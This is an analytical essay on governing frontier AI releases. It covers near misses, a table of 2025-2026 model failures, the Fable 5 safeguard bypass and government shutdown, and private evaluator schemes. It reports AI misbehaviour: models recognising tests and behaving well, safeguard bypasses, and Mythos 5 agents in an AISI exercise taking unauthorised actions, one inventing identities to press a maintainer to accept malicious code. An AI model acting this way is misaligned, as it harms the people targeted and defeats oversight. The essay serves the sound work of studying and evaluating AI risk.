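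Once a model's weights are published, nobody can take them back, but the harm may still be repairable. If criminals use an open-weight model to find holes in software, the owners can fix the holes. Comparable closed models tend to appear some months earlier, and their developers can watch for misuse, so there is usually some warning. But the danger may be greater than this warning suggests, because anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards and work unobserved.

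Dangerous knowledge can spread even if the model that produced it is gone. Bostrom describes Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice and accidentally created a deadly mousepox virus. It killed all the unvaccinated mice it infected and half of the vaccinated ones. Scientists suspected that a similar change would make smallpox deadlier, and the researchers soon published their work.

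This was a clear warning, and the virus was no danger to humans. But would-be attackers could also learn from the published work what to try. A public report of an AI model's near miss could help them in the same way, which is a good reason to let developers report such cases to an authority in confidence. Testers can at least look for this kind of failure directly, by asking the model for the dangerous knowledge before anyone else does.

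Physical catastrophes give useful warning when the damage grows in proportion to its cause, but in epidemics it does not. If each infected person infects 0.9 others on average, an outbreak that starts with one person ends after about ten cases. At 1.1, it may keep growing until it has reached much of the population. Several small outbreaks could therefore look reassuring shortly before a very large one.

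People can also draw different conclusions from the same accident. At Three Mile Island, a reactor overheated and released radioactive gas. Wildavsky took this as evidence that accidents are part of life and that people learn from them. He acknowledged that critics could take it as evidence that the industry had not tried hard enough to prevent accidents.

*Loss of control* means that an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and nobody can stop or correct it. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent system that turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device because somebody asked it to solve a mathematical problem. Today's models sometimes deceive people or get around restrictions, but they are still weak enough to stop. This behavior is a real warning that developers can study at little risk.

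Near misses may become rarer as the danger grows. A system capable of resisting control could probably also recognise a test, as GPT-5.2 usually did, and behave well in it. If developers saw fewer near misses next year, their models might be safer, or might have become better at hiding what they would do. Records of ordinary use would help show which was true, as long as the model did not suspect that someone was reading them.

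### Why a clean record proves little

No AI system has caused an existential catastrophe. For several reasons this is weak evidence that none will.

Frontier AI has a short history. Even if the chance of a catastrophe were 63 per cent each year, there would be a 5 per cent chance of getting through three years without one. Over ten years, an annual chance of 26 per cent would give the same 5 per cent chance. The models also change, so the safety of the 2024 models is weak evidence that the 2027 models will be safe.

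Another difficulty is that some catastrophes would leave nobody to record them. Suppose the yearly chance of such a catastrophe is 0.1 per cent in many worlds and 10 per cent in equally many others. After ten years, people survive in 99 per cent of the safer worlds and 35 per cent of the riskier ones. The survivors in all these worlds have the same record, with no such catastrophe in it, whereas airlines with different safety standards build up different crash records.

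Philosophers disagree about how much survivors can learn from their survival alone. Some think it shows almost nothing, because nobody could have observed anything else. Others think it is evidence of lower risk, because most survivors live in the safer worlds. On the second view, someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should now give the lower rate a probability of 74 per cent, which still leaves about one chance in four that the risk is 10 per cent a year.

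This difficulty does not affect disasters that leave many witnesses, such as a pathogen that kills a million people or a long power failure. The absence of such disasters so far is ordinary evidence that the risk is low, though limited by the short history. For both kinds of disaster, near misses are better evidence than a clean record, because people in a riskier world should have seen more of them.

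### The costs of delay

Defenders of market testing can reasonably reply that few failures are irreversible on a large scale. Most AI model failures are more like an invented reference or a deleted folder, and a procedure fit for pathogens would be absurd for those. Defenders also have good reason to argue that requiring a second approval makes sense only for the gravest failures, because it can hold back many sound models for each dangerous one it stops.

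Delay can also do permanent harm. A patient may die while an authority examines a model that would have found the right treatment. The OECD makes a similar point about climate policy. A government that waits for better science avoids spending money it cannot recover, but warming and damage continue in the meantime, and some of that is also irreversible.

In the two-period example, waiting was better than release by only 1. If the delay did lasting harm worth more than that, the authority should release the model even though a perfect test was available. Delaying a model that could have found a flaw in hospital software before a criminal did may be enough.

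Wildavsky would add that richer societies are safer, so anything that slows growth leads to more deaths. This has been broadly true historically, but it is a less reliable guide to small changes. Katzman notes that people in Utah lived much longer than people in Nevada, even though Nevada was richer.

These costs do not cancel Bostrom's argument. A one-year delay loses one year of benefits, including some lives that would have been saved, while an existential catastrophe loses the benefits of every later year as well. This is a strong reason to accept a short delay if it lowers the risk, but a much weaker reason to accept a delay of 40 years, or one that leaves a less careful developer abroad to release a similar model.

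The size of the possible loss is not enough to decide whether to release a model. If any chance of an irreversible catastrophe were enough to forbid a release, it would also be enough to forbid delay, because the world might need the delayed model to stop an engineered pandemic. Somebody has to compare the probability of catastrophe from release with the probability from delay, and for most of these dangers nobody has good estimates of either.

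What the developer and the authority do during the delay therefore matters more than its length. According to the OECD, people gain nothing by waiting if further information cannot resolve the ignorance. A 30-day hold in which skilled testers try to get the model to help with a nerve agent may reveal what the developer and the authority need to know. If the model sits in a queue for those 30 days, the authority learns nothing and the public loses a month of the model's benefits.

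## Who found the known failures, and when

In 2025 and 2026, users, rivals, independent testers, governments and the developers themselves found serious failures in frontier models. The table lists eleven well-documented cases in roughly chronological order.

| Failure | Who found it | Before or after release | How long it took | Could anyone undo the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flatters its users (April 2025) | Users, though some of OpenAI's testers had been uneasy | After | About two days | Partly: OpenAI restored the old version, but people had already acted on the advice |
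| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 help with misuse (mid-2025) | A rival, Anthropic | After | Two months or more | No known harm |
| Grok praises Hitler (July 2025) | Users | After | Hours | Partly: many people had seen the posts |
| Attackers can hijack ChatGPT Agent (2025) | A government evaluator, CAISI | After | Under two months | No known harm |
| Grok makes sexual images of real people (December 2025 to January 2026) | Users and victims | After | Days | No |
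| Mythos Preview has formidable hacking ability (April 2026) | Its developer, Anthropic | Before | During in-house tests | No known harm |
| GPT-5.5's safeguards have a universal bypass (April 2026) | A government evaluator, AISI | During safeguard tests | Six hours | No known harm |
| Fable 5's safeguards have a partial bypass (June 2026) | AISI | Before | Hours for single answers, two more days for longer tasks | No known harm |
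| Fable 5's safeguards have a narrow bypass (June 2026) | Amazon, an investor in Anthropic | After | About two days | No known harm |
| Mythos 5 agents target real people (July 2026) | AISI | After a limited release | Seven weeks from release, three days from the first incident | Apparently yes |
| Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have cheap bypasses (July 2026) | An independent evaluator, FAR.AI | After | During one set of tests | No known harm |

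Users found the three failures that did the most visible harm. Specialists found the dangerous abilities and the weak safeguards.

### What users noticed

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it praised almost anything they wrote, including plainly bad plans, and encouraged angry or impulsive decisions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

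OpenAI published an unusually frank account a few days later. Its standard tests had looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. The testers had therefore noticed a sign of trouble before release, but OpenAI made the wrong decision.

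Users also helped cause the failure. OpenAI had started using their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training, and people often like being flattered. People probably noticed the failure so quickly because it was extreme. Milder flattery can last much longer. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models that summer, almost all of them still showed some.

The first Grok failure was even easier to see. On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted praise of Hitler and other antisemitic remarks publicly on the social network X. xAI traced the posts to a change in the software and instructions around the model, and said that the underlying model was not the cause. The change had been live for about 16 hours. If xAI was right, a licensing authority could have tested the model thoroughly before release and found nothing wrong. To catch this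 fault, it would have had to check every later change to the instructions, which a developer can make overnight.

Market testing did much worse with Grok's image tool. From late December 2025, X users could ask Grok to alter photographs that other people had posted, and many asked it to undress real women. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. X limited the tool to paying subscribers on 9 January 2026 and announced a block on such edits of real people several days later. By then, regulators in several countries were investigating.

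Many people knew about this failure within days, but the users who met it most often were getting the pictures they had asked for, and the victims had no subscription to cancel. A tester could have found the fault before release by asking for one such picture, so even a crude licensing test would probably have done better than the market.

### What specialists found

OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on the web for users. CAISI's testers combined these flaws with a trick that hijacks the AI, and took over a user's session in about half of their attempts. CAISI had early access to the product, but it found the flaws in the version already on sale. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

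AISI has concentrated on bypasses. It found one in every system it tested for a major report in December 2025, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards 'improving' but still 'vulnerable', report finds* (2025). The most serious kind is a *universal* bypass, which works for many different forbidden requests. AISI needed only six hours to find one for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) from the Washington think tank CNAS, but few customers would spend that long trying.

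FAR.AI, a research group, measures how much an attacker would have to spend to bypass a model's safeguards. In July 2026 it tried to get four leading models to help with chemical, biological and computer attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports no universal bypass of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol for less than an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could be bypassed for far less, and the costs differed by a factor of more than a hundred. Buyers could not have got this comparison from ordinary use, and it came from a group with no model to sell.

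### Anthropic holds back Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview is the clearest example of a developer finding a danger and acting on it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the model only to a limited group of cyber defenders and suppliers of critical software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company had decided that no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release. Mondaq notes that Mythos reportedly found flaws that human researchers had missed for decades in widely used systems. The early users could start repairing such flaws before the public had a comparable model.

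No licensing law made Anthropic do this, so a company in a fierce commercial race will sometimes give up sales for safety. But one case is weak evidence that its competitors would do the same, and the danger in this case was easy to recognise. Anthropic had tests for hacking ability, and the results were dramatic. OpenAI had no equivalent test for the problem that made its expert testers uneasy about GPT-4o.

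### The launch of Fable 5

Anthropic released a public version, Fable 5, on 9 June. It is the same model as Mythos 5, which went to the Glasswing partners that day, but with more safeguards. Small AI systems called *classifiers* monitor each conversation. If they detect a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic set the classifiers cautiously and said that they were triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, sometimes by harmless requests.

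The long tests before the launch included a programme that paid outsiders for flaws they found, and more than 1,000 hours of work produced no universal bypass. Another outside tester tried 30 publicly known bypass techniques on single requests for help with computer attacks, and Fable 5 refused every time.

AISI's red team could extract harmful answers to single questions within a few hours, according to its leader, Xander Davies, quoted in SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). After two more days of work, the team's bypass sometimes also worked on tasks with several steps. Davies called this "substantial progress" towards a universal bypass.

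Anthropic mentioned AISI's progress in its launch announcement and released the model anyway. It argued that nobody can prevent every bypass, so a developer should make bypasses slow and expensive enough that it can catch attackers before they do much harm. To help catch them, it began keeping records of all Fable conversations for 30 days.

According to a source close to Anthropic quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the company had told American officials about the launch several times beforehand, and they did not object. Another person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release (Freifeld and Shepardson, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

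### Three days in June

Amazon owns a large stake in Anthropic, sells access to Anthropic's models and makes its own models. On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the researchers got the model to identify several software flaws by wording their requests in a particular way. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

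On Friday at 1 p.m. Washington time, officials telephoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to Axios's source at the company. At 5.21 p.m. Anthropic received a formal order barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model, wherever they lived. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m., three days after its release.

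Market testing found the bypass in about two days, much as its supporters would expect. But a government order took the model away, and no customer had to change supplier. The government acted on evidence from a company, although government testers had worked on the same safeguards before the launch.

### The government's account

Officials gave several reasons for the order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in his letter to Anthropic that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia might use the models. His department had never used this power before, and export-control experts told Freifeld and Shepardson that the power might not cover a model that customers use remotely.

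David Sacks, a White House adviser, put more weight on Anthropic's response. He said, according to Fortune (2026), that a trusted partner of both sides had found the bypass. The administration then asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and by Sacks's account Amodei refused. A senior official accused the company of "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. People close to Anthropic deny that it refused to fix anything, and say that officials gave it no details of the problem when they first called.

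In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told Congress that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reports that he named CAISI as the part of the Commerce Department that makes such assessments. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, and said the law did not require them to.

The government may have had another reason for the order. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* connects the order to worries that an organisation in China had gained access to Mythos. If so, the bypass may have been only part of the government's concern, and criticism of Amazon's finding would not settle whether the order was justified.

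### Anthropic's account and the outside experts

Anthropic argued that the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. When the company tested other models on the same tasks, several less capable ones found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest, could also write the same demonstration code. Anthropic objected that if the government applied this standard to everyone, no frontier developer could release a new model, because all of their safeguards have narrow bypasses. The company had said at the launch that people would find such bypasses in Fable 5.

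Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, read Amazon's paper at Anthropic's request. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers got the model to do ordinary defensive work, in several steps that required some manual work. Defenders need a model to find flaws, repair them and test the repairs. In her view, Anthropic could not remove this ability without making the model worse at defence.

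More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They wrote that other commercial and open-source models, including Chinese ones, could reproduce the results, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. The signatures provide less independent support than their number suggests, because Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper. The others were judging from public descriptions and their experience with similar models.

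Anthropic's best evidence is its comparison with other models. The company had an interest in the result, but anyone who has the paper can repeat the test. If a small, cheap model writes the same code, withdrawing Fable 5 from the public does little to stop an attacker.

The government's best reply is that the other models were less dangerous to begin with. An official told Axios that none of them had reached the level of Mythos, so the government did not consider them threats to national security. It is reasonable to worry more about a bypass when the model is more capable, and to worry that someone who has found a narrow bypass may go on to find a wider one. But AISI's bypass, which was already producing harmful answers before the launch, would have been stronger evidence for this concern than Amazon's.

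On the public evidence, the order looks more like a false rejection than a well-founded recall. Anthropic reports that CAISI later tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own specialists thought highly of the safeguards that the order had treated as inadequate. Secret evidence about China could still change this conclusion.

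### How Fable 5 came back

On 26 June the Commerce Department let American organisations on an approved list use Mythos 5 again (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). It withdrew the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 became publicly available again on 1 July.

News reports differ on how long the shutdown lasted. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* gives two weeks, and DW gives about three weeks. According to the dates in Anthropic's announcements, the controls lasted 18 days, and the public was without Fable 5 for between 18 and 19 days. Two weeks is correct only for the first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5.

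Fable 5 returned with an additional classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during everyday programming. If Anthropic and Moussouris are right about the technique, this change made the public only slightly safer and made the tool less useful to programmers. Moussouris later complained that "trigger-happy" safeguards were hindering defenders and leaving flaws unfixed. Anthropic adjusted its safeguards again when it released Fable 5.1 in September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

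The shutdown also caused harm. A British member of parliament said dozens of hospitals and companies in Britain had lost access overnight. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the American government over its loss of access.

It is still unclear what changed the government's mind. Lutnick referred to a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users, but Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* did not establish which changes had mattered. Besides the new classifier, Anthropic had promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, quick reports of serious bypasses, and computing power for tests.

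Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives had already asked which tests the department relied on for the order, whether it had applied them to every developer's models, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). The Cato Institute, which opposes licensing, wrote after the models returned that nobody knew what had made them too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. It thought the arrangement was in some ways worse than an FDA for AI, because the FDA has to give technical reasons and hear appeals.

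### Rating a bypass

Much of the dispute was about how serious the bypass was, and there was no agreed way to measure this. Anthropic is now drafting a severity measure with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It is based on how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn the bypass into a real attack, and how easily other people could learn the technique.

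CNAS proposes a similar scale that also accounts for whether the bypass works on long tasks or only for single answers. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported bypass and try it on other developers' models before the government decides what to do.

Amazon's finding would probably have scored low on either scale, both for what it added to existing tools and for the range of attacks it helped with. AISI's would probably have scored higher for range. Officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes, but they could have learned most of this by running the same requests on a few other models, which should take days at most.

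### An accident during a government test

Six weeks after the shutdown, a government tester had a serious failure of its own. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise in July 2026, in which AI agents tried to break into a simulated computer network. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

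In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several identities to press the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no lasting harm, but says that only human vigilance prevented it in several cases.

Customers would probably not have discovered this behaviour, because AISI had switched off the safeguards against hacking and given the agents open access to the internet. AISI could do that only because it had privileged access, which also made the incident possible. AISI had not set up live monitoring of the exercise, and the unauthorised actions began on 25 July, three days before a general security alarm revealed them. Staff then stopped all the runs within an hour. A licensing authority that runs tests like these needs to contain them at least as carefully as developers do.

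The incident also shows how much a test's results depend on its design. Before launching Mythos 5, Anthropic ran its own automated assessment and found a low level of misbehaviour, similar to Opus 4.8's. But in AISI's exercise, about one in five of the 43 Mythos 5 runs included unauthorised actions.

That figure is weak evidence about ordinary use. Some of the instructions contained mistakes that made the task look impossible by permitted means, and the agents may have believed the people they contacted were part of the exercise. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so a single episode could lead to several others.

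### Failures missing from the record

The division of labour in the table fits what the theory predicts, but percentages based on the eleven cases would be misleading. The table includes only failures that somebody found, published and documented well, and some organisations publish much more than others. Four of the cases involve Anthropic's models, partly because Anthropic lets outsiders test them and reports some of what they find. FAR.AI's results suggest that Anthropic's safeguards are among the strongest. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, so its successes are probably missing from the table.

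Nobody can count undiscovered failures directly, but testers could estimate their number much as ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake. Ecologists catch some fish, mark and release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks. Suppose one evaluator finds 20 ways to bypass a model's safeguards, a second finds 15, and 5 are on both lists. The second evaluator has found a quarter of the first one's bypasses. If it has also found about a quarter of all bypasses, the total is about 15 × 4 = 60. Together the two evaluators have found 30 different bypasses, so about 30 remain undiscovered.

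This works only if the evaluators search independently. Evaluators who use similar methods will tend to find the same bypasses, which makes their lists look more complete. If they had 10 bypasses in common, for example, the same calculation would give a total of 30, and they would seem to have missed only 5. Even a rough estimate would be useful, but evaluators would have to share their full lists, and today they mostly publish selected findings. AISI is now searching the records of its past tests for similar incidents it may have missed, so it does not assume its own list is complete.

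Failures that testing prevented are also hard to count. The downside of holding back Mythos Preview is fairly clear, since the public waited about two months for a model of that class. The benefit depends on what criminals would have done with Mythos Preview in April, which nobody can observe. The record therefore makes careful developers and strict authorities look less useful than they are. But an authority can also overstate its usefulness by claiming that any quiet year proves its tests are working.

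Most importantly, nobody has licensed a group of frontier models under published rules, so there is no comparison group for the models that developers released on their own judgement. Fable 5 cannot serve as the comparison because governments tested it before release, companies tested it afterwards, and the order that removed it followed no published standard. China requires tests but does not publish the results.

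The American review of hacking ability could eventually allow a fair comparison between reviewed and unreviewed models. It applies only to models that score above a threshold, and models just above it should be much like those just below. The government has not yet published the threshold or the results. If it did, researchers could follow both groups after release and see whether the reviewed models had fewer serious failures. A clear answer would take years because there are so few frontier models.

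## Competing private evaluators under a government licence

Government testing offices are short of staff, and developers have reasons not to look too hard for faults in their own models. One proposed solution is for the government to license several private organisations, which would compete for the work of examining developers.

Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out this idea in 2023 under the name *regulatory markets*. The government decides what result it wants, such as a limit on serious accidents, and licenses private regulators that can show how they would achieve it. Each regulator designs its own rules and tests. Every developer must hire a regulator but is free to choose and switch between them. The government mainly supervises the regulators and withdraws the licence of any that fails to achieve the result.

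### Ball's certificates

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) turned this into a detailed plan, in which a public commission licenses private bodies that are technically competent and independent of the industry. Each body publishes safety and security standards and once a year audits the developers that have voluntarily joined it.

In return, a certified developer gets protection from lawsuits over harm that other people do by misusing its models. The protection doesn't cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, or a developer that behaves recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. Ball compares AI to electricity, arguing that nobody expects a power company to pay for crimes its customers commit with its power. He would also accept a weaker shield, such as one covering only damage below $500 million.

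This reward has a drawback, because lawsuits are one of the few ways to make developers pay for harm to outsiders. The public exchanges a weak check for a stronger one if the private body is good at finding dangers, but gives up the lawsuits for little in return if the body is careless.

In his 2026 Hyperdimensional essay, Ball suggests other rewards. The government could let only certified developers operate, or buy models only from them. He expects banks and other regulated businesses to avoid uncertified developers even without such rules. He prefers private bodies to a public agency because they can pay technical experts more, buy computing power faster and win acceptance abroad more easily. Ball had ties to Fathom, a non-profit that promotes this design.

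### The bills of 2026

In June 2026 two members of Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a discussion draft called *The Great American AI Act* (2026). It would require some frontier developers to hire a private evaluator, which it calls an *independent verification organisation* (IVO). According to Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the requirement would apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and CAISI would license the IVOs.

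The sponsors introduced a revised version of this part in July as the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need an IVO. An organisation that wants a licence would propose its own tests, and a new official in the Commerce Department would grant the licence only if every part of the plan was adequate. The IVO would then report to the developer and the government at the same time, at least every six months.

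An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend the model. A provisional order expires after 45 days, and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary makes a fresh finding, according to Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The consequences are less clear if the IVO finds a serious weakness but no imminent catastrophe, because the bill leaves the rules on when a developer must fix a fault to later regulations. Fathom (2026) supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to act early.

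The bill's goal is also very broad. Precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, with each weighted by likelihood and size. Read literally, this would let a model with $50 billion of benefits pass despite a 4 per cent chance of a trillion-dollar disaster, because the expected loss is $40 billion. Another honest evaluator might put the chance at 6 per cent and fail the same model. Hadfield and Clark's scheme needs a goal that the government can measure, but this one depends on probabilities that nobody knows well.

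| | Regulatory markets | Ball's 2025 plan | FRONTIER Act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who sets the goal?** | Government | Private bodies, with a focus on injury and property loss | Congress, in broad terms | The companies |
| **Who chooses the tests?** | Private regulator | Private body | IVO, with government approval | No fixed rule |
| **Who hires and pays the evaluator?** | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
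| **What does passing bring?** | Permission to operate | Protection from some lawsuits | No separate reward | No legal benefit |
| **What can government do about a bad evaluator?** | Withdraw its licence | Withdraw its licence, which also ends its clients' protection | Withdraw its licence | Nothing under the accord |

### What the design takes from each system

Competition is supposed to bring a variety of methods. One evaluator might hire biologists to attack a model, another might read the developer's internal records, and a third might build software that monitors the model continuously. If one method works much better, the other evaluators can copy it. A single authority would have to guess in advance which method to use.

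The design borrows from licensing a common minimum standard, the power to remove a bad evaluator, and much deeper access than a customer has. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that outsiders can properly check a developer's safety claims only if they see non-public information under secure conditions. IVOs would have a legal right of access to a developer's unredacted records, staff and systems, and would also assess models the developer uses only internally.

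The government still needs to understand testing, because it has to judge whether each evaluator's plan is good enough. Judging these plans is a smaller job than testing every model, and a small office could probably do it well for five or six evaluators.

Competing evaluators may be less varied than they seem, since they can share blind spots, as AI judges often do. The FRONTIER Act also lets IVOs subcontract parts of their work. If four IVOs all hire the same laboratory to test for biological dangers, a developer will get the same laboratory's pathogen test whichever IVO it chooses.

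### Choosing a lenient evaluator

In all four arrangements, the developer hires and pays the evaluator. Most developers would like a quick, cheap approval, and an evaluator that finds too many problems may lose the contract. With six developers and three evaluators, each evaluator has two clients on average, so losing one would cost it about half its income.

The problem arises even if every evaluator is honest. If a developer can try one evaluator after another until one approves, the unilateralist's curse applies again, this time to evaluators instead of developers. Sending each report to the government, as the FRONTIER Act requires, makes it harder for a developer to hide a bad result and try another evaluator.

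Ball's main safeguard is that the commission can withdraw a lenient evaluator's licence if the evaluator overlooks a danger and a major harm follows. Every developer the evaluator has certified would then lose protection from lawsuits, so developers would have a reason to avoid evaluators known for leniency. Ball calls this a blunt instrument, meant only for serious misconduct.

Competition between licensed private evaluators would work better for common harms than for rare ones. If lax evaluation leaves a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, there is a 95 per cent chance of no catastrophe in five years. During that time the lax evaluator looks as good as a strict one and probably costs less.

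The government may also hesitate to carry out the threat if it would affect half the industry. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, only four very large firms were left. When one of them, KPMG, admitted in 2005 that it had sold fraudulent tax shelters, prosecutors agreed to a settlement that kept it in business.

The FRONTIER Act gives evaluators a more useful incentive. An IVO can lose its licence if a model it has verified proves too dangerous, but not if it had reported the problem and recommended adequate repairs that the developer failed to make. Reporting bad news is therefore the safest course for the IVO. But the bill also protects IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes. A victim could sue only for death or serious injury and would have to prove wilful misconduct, so a careless IVO would risk its licence and reputation but would not have to pay damages.

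### The experiment in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat had a similar arrangement for factory pollution. Certain plants had to have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year. The state's pollution board approved the auditors, but the plants chose and paid them.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different system at 473 plants, which the researchers ran with the board. They left about half the plants, chosen at random, under the old rules. At the others, they assigned auditors at random and paid them all a fixed fee from a central fund. Technical staff returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat ones.

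Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the repeat measurements showed that the true share was 59 per cent. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which suggests that some auditors had not measured anything.

Under the new rules, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the plants that polluted most. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the difference came from their incentives rather than their character.

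This is the best available evidence on lenient evaluators, and it is discouraging for schemes that rely on licences alone, because the auditors who misreported already had official approval. The result for emissions is more encouraging. Plants cut their emissions because they expected the board to learn the truth and act on it. But the trial changed several rules at once, so it can't show how much each one contributed.

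### Applying the remedies to AI

*Central payment* should be the easiest to copy. Each developer would pay a fee into a public fund, and the fund would pay the evaluators. These developers spend billions of dollars a year on AI, so even an expensive evaluation would cost them relatively little. The FRONTIER Act takes only a small step in this direction. It forbids developers to make an auditor's payment depend on the result of a separate yearly audit, which checks whether they follow their own safety plans. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can hire a different one the next year.

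Random assignment would stop developers from choosing a lenient evaluator, but it would also end competition for clients, which is central to Hadfield and Clark's idea. Evaluators could instead compete on accuracy, with the government assigning more work to those that find real dangers first and less to those whose findings turn out to be wrong. An evaluator needs months to learn how a developer's systems work, so it would make sense for each assignment to last two or three years. It would also make sense to draw cyber and biological evaluators from separate lists.

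*Repeat checks* are harder. An emissions reading has a true value and a legal limit, so a second measurement soon exposes a false reading. Some AI tests can be repeated too. If one evaluator reports that a safeguard blocked all of 10,000 attacks, another team can rerun a sample of them on a saved copy of the model. But nobody can measure in this way whether a company's precautions are "adequate". Testing evaluators on models with planted flaws would at least show which ones search well. The FRONTIER Act would let the government order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, which is a good start, though the Act doesn't require any such checks.

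Paying evaluators for accuracy could backfire where the truth is uncertain. They would have a reason to report whatever they expect the second team to report, and the variety that justifies having several evaluators would disappear. Bonuses for finding planted flaws or demonstrable dangers are safer.

All four remedies depend on having enough experts. Ball suggests making evaluators sell their shares in AI companies, keeping people who recently worked in the industry off their boards, and limiting the proportion of former industry staff. These rules would make evaluators more independent but leave them fewer people to hire. People also commonly move into the industry. A member of the writing group for the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, a study of California's AI law, has since joined Anthropic, and Ball, who was on its advisory group, has joined OpenAI.

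The shortage could delay the scheme. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to hire an IVO starting one year after the government first licenses one that can take on a client. If no organisation qualifies, the duty never begins. If only one or two do, random assignment makes little difference, and the government will find it very hard to withdraw a licence.

Repeat checks also need skilled officials. The Great American AI Act draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI and let it pay experts more than the normal government scale. Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) gives CAISI's current funding as $15 million, more than the $10 million in press reports but still very little for this work.

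### Insurers as evaluators

An insurer also examines its clients, and it loses money if it misses a danger. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when this makes the clients safer. Insurance can easily make them less safe, because a company that no longer has to pay for its accidents has less reason to prevent them, a problem economists call *moral hazard*. Insurers can respond by leaving part of the loss with the client, charging riskier clients more, inspecting them, and refusing to cover those that ignore safety rules. Insurance reduces harm overall only if these measures outweigh the moral hazard.

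Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, expects insurers to help most with catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than the customer, where ordinary market pressure is weakest. A developer might be unable to pay for such an accident, and might also be overconfident or rushing to beat its rivals. An insurer that would have to pay could counteract some of this.

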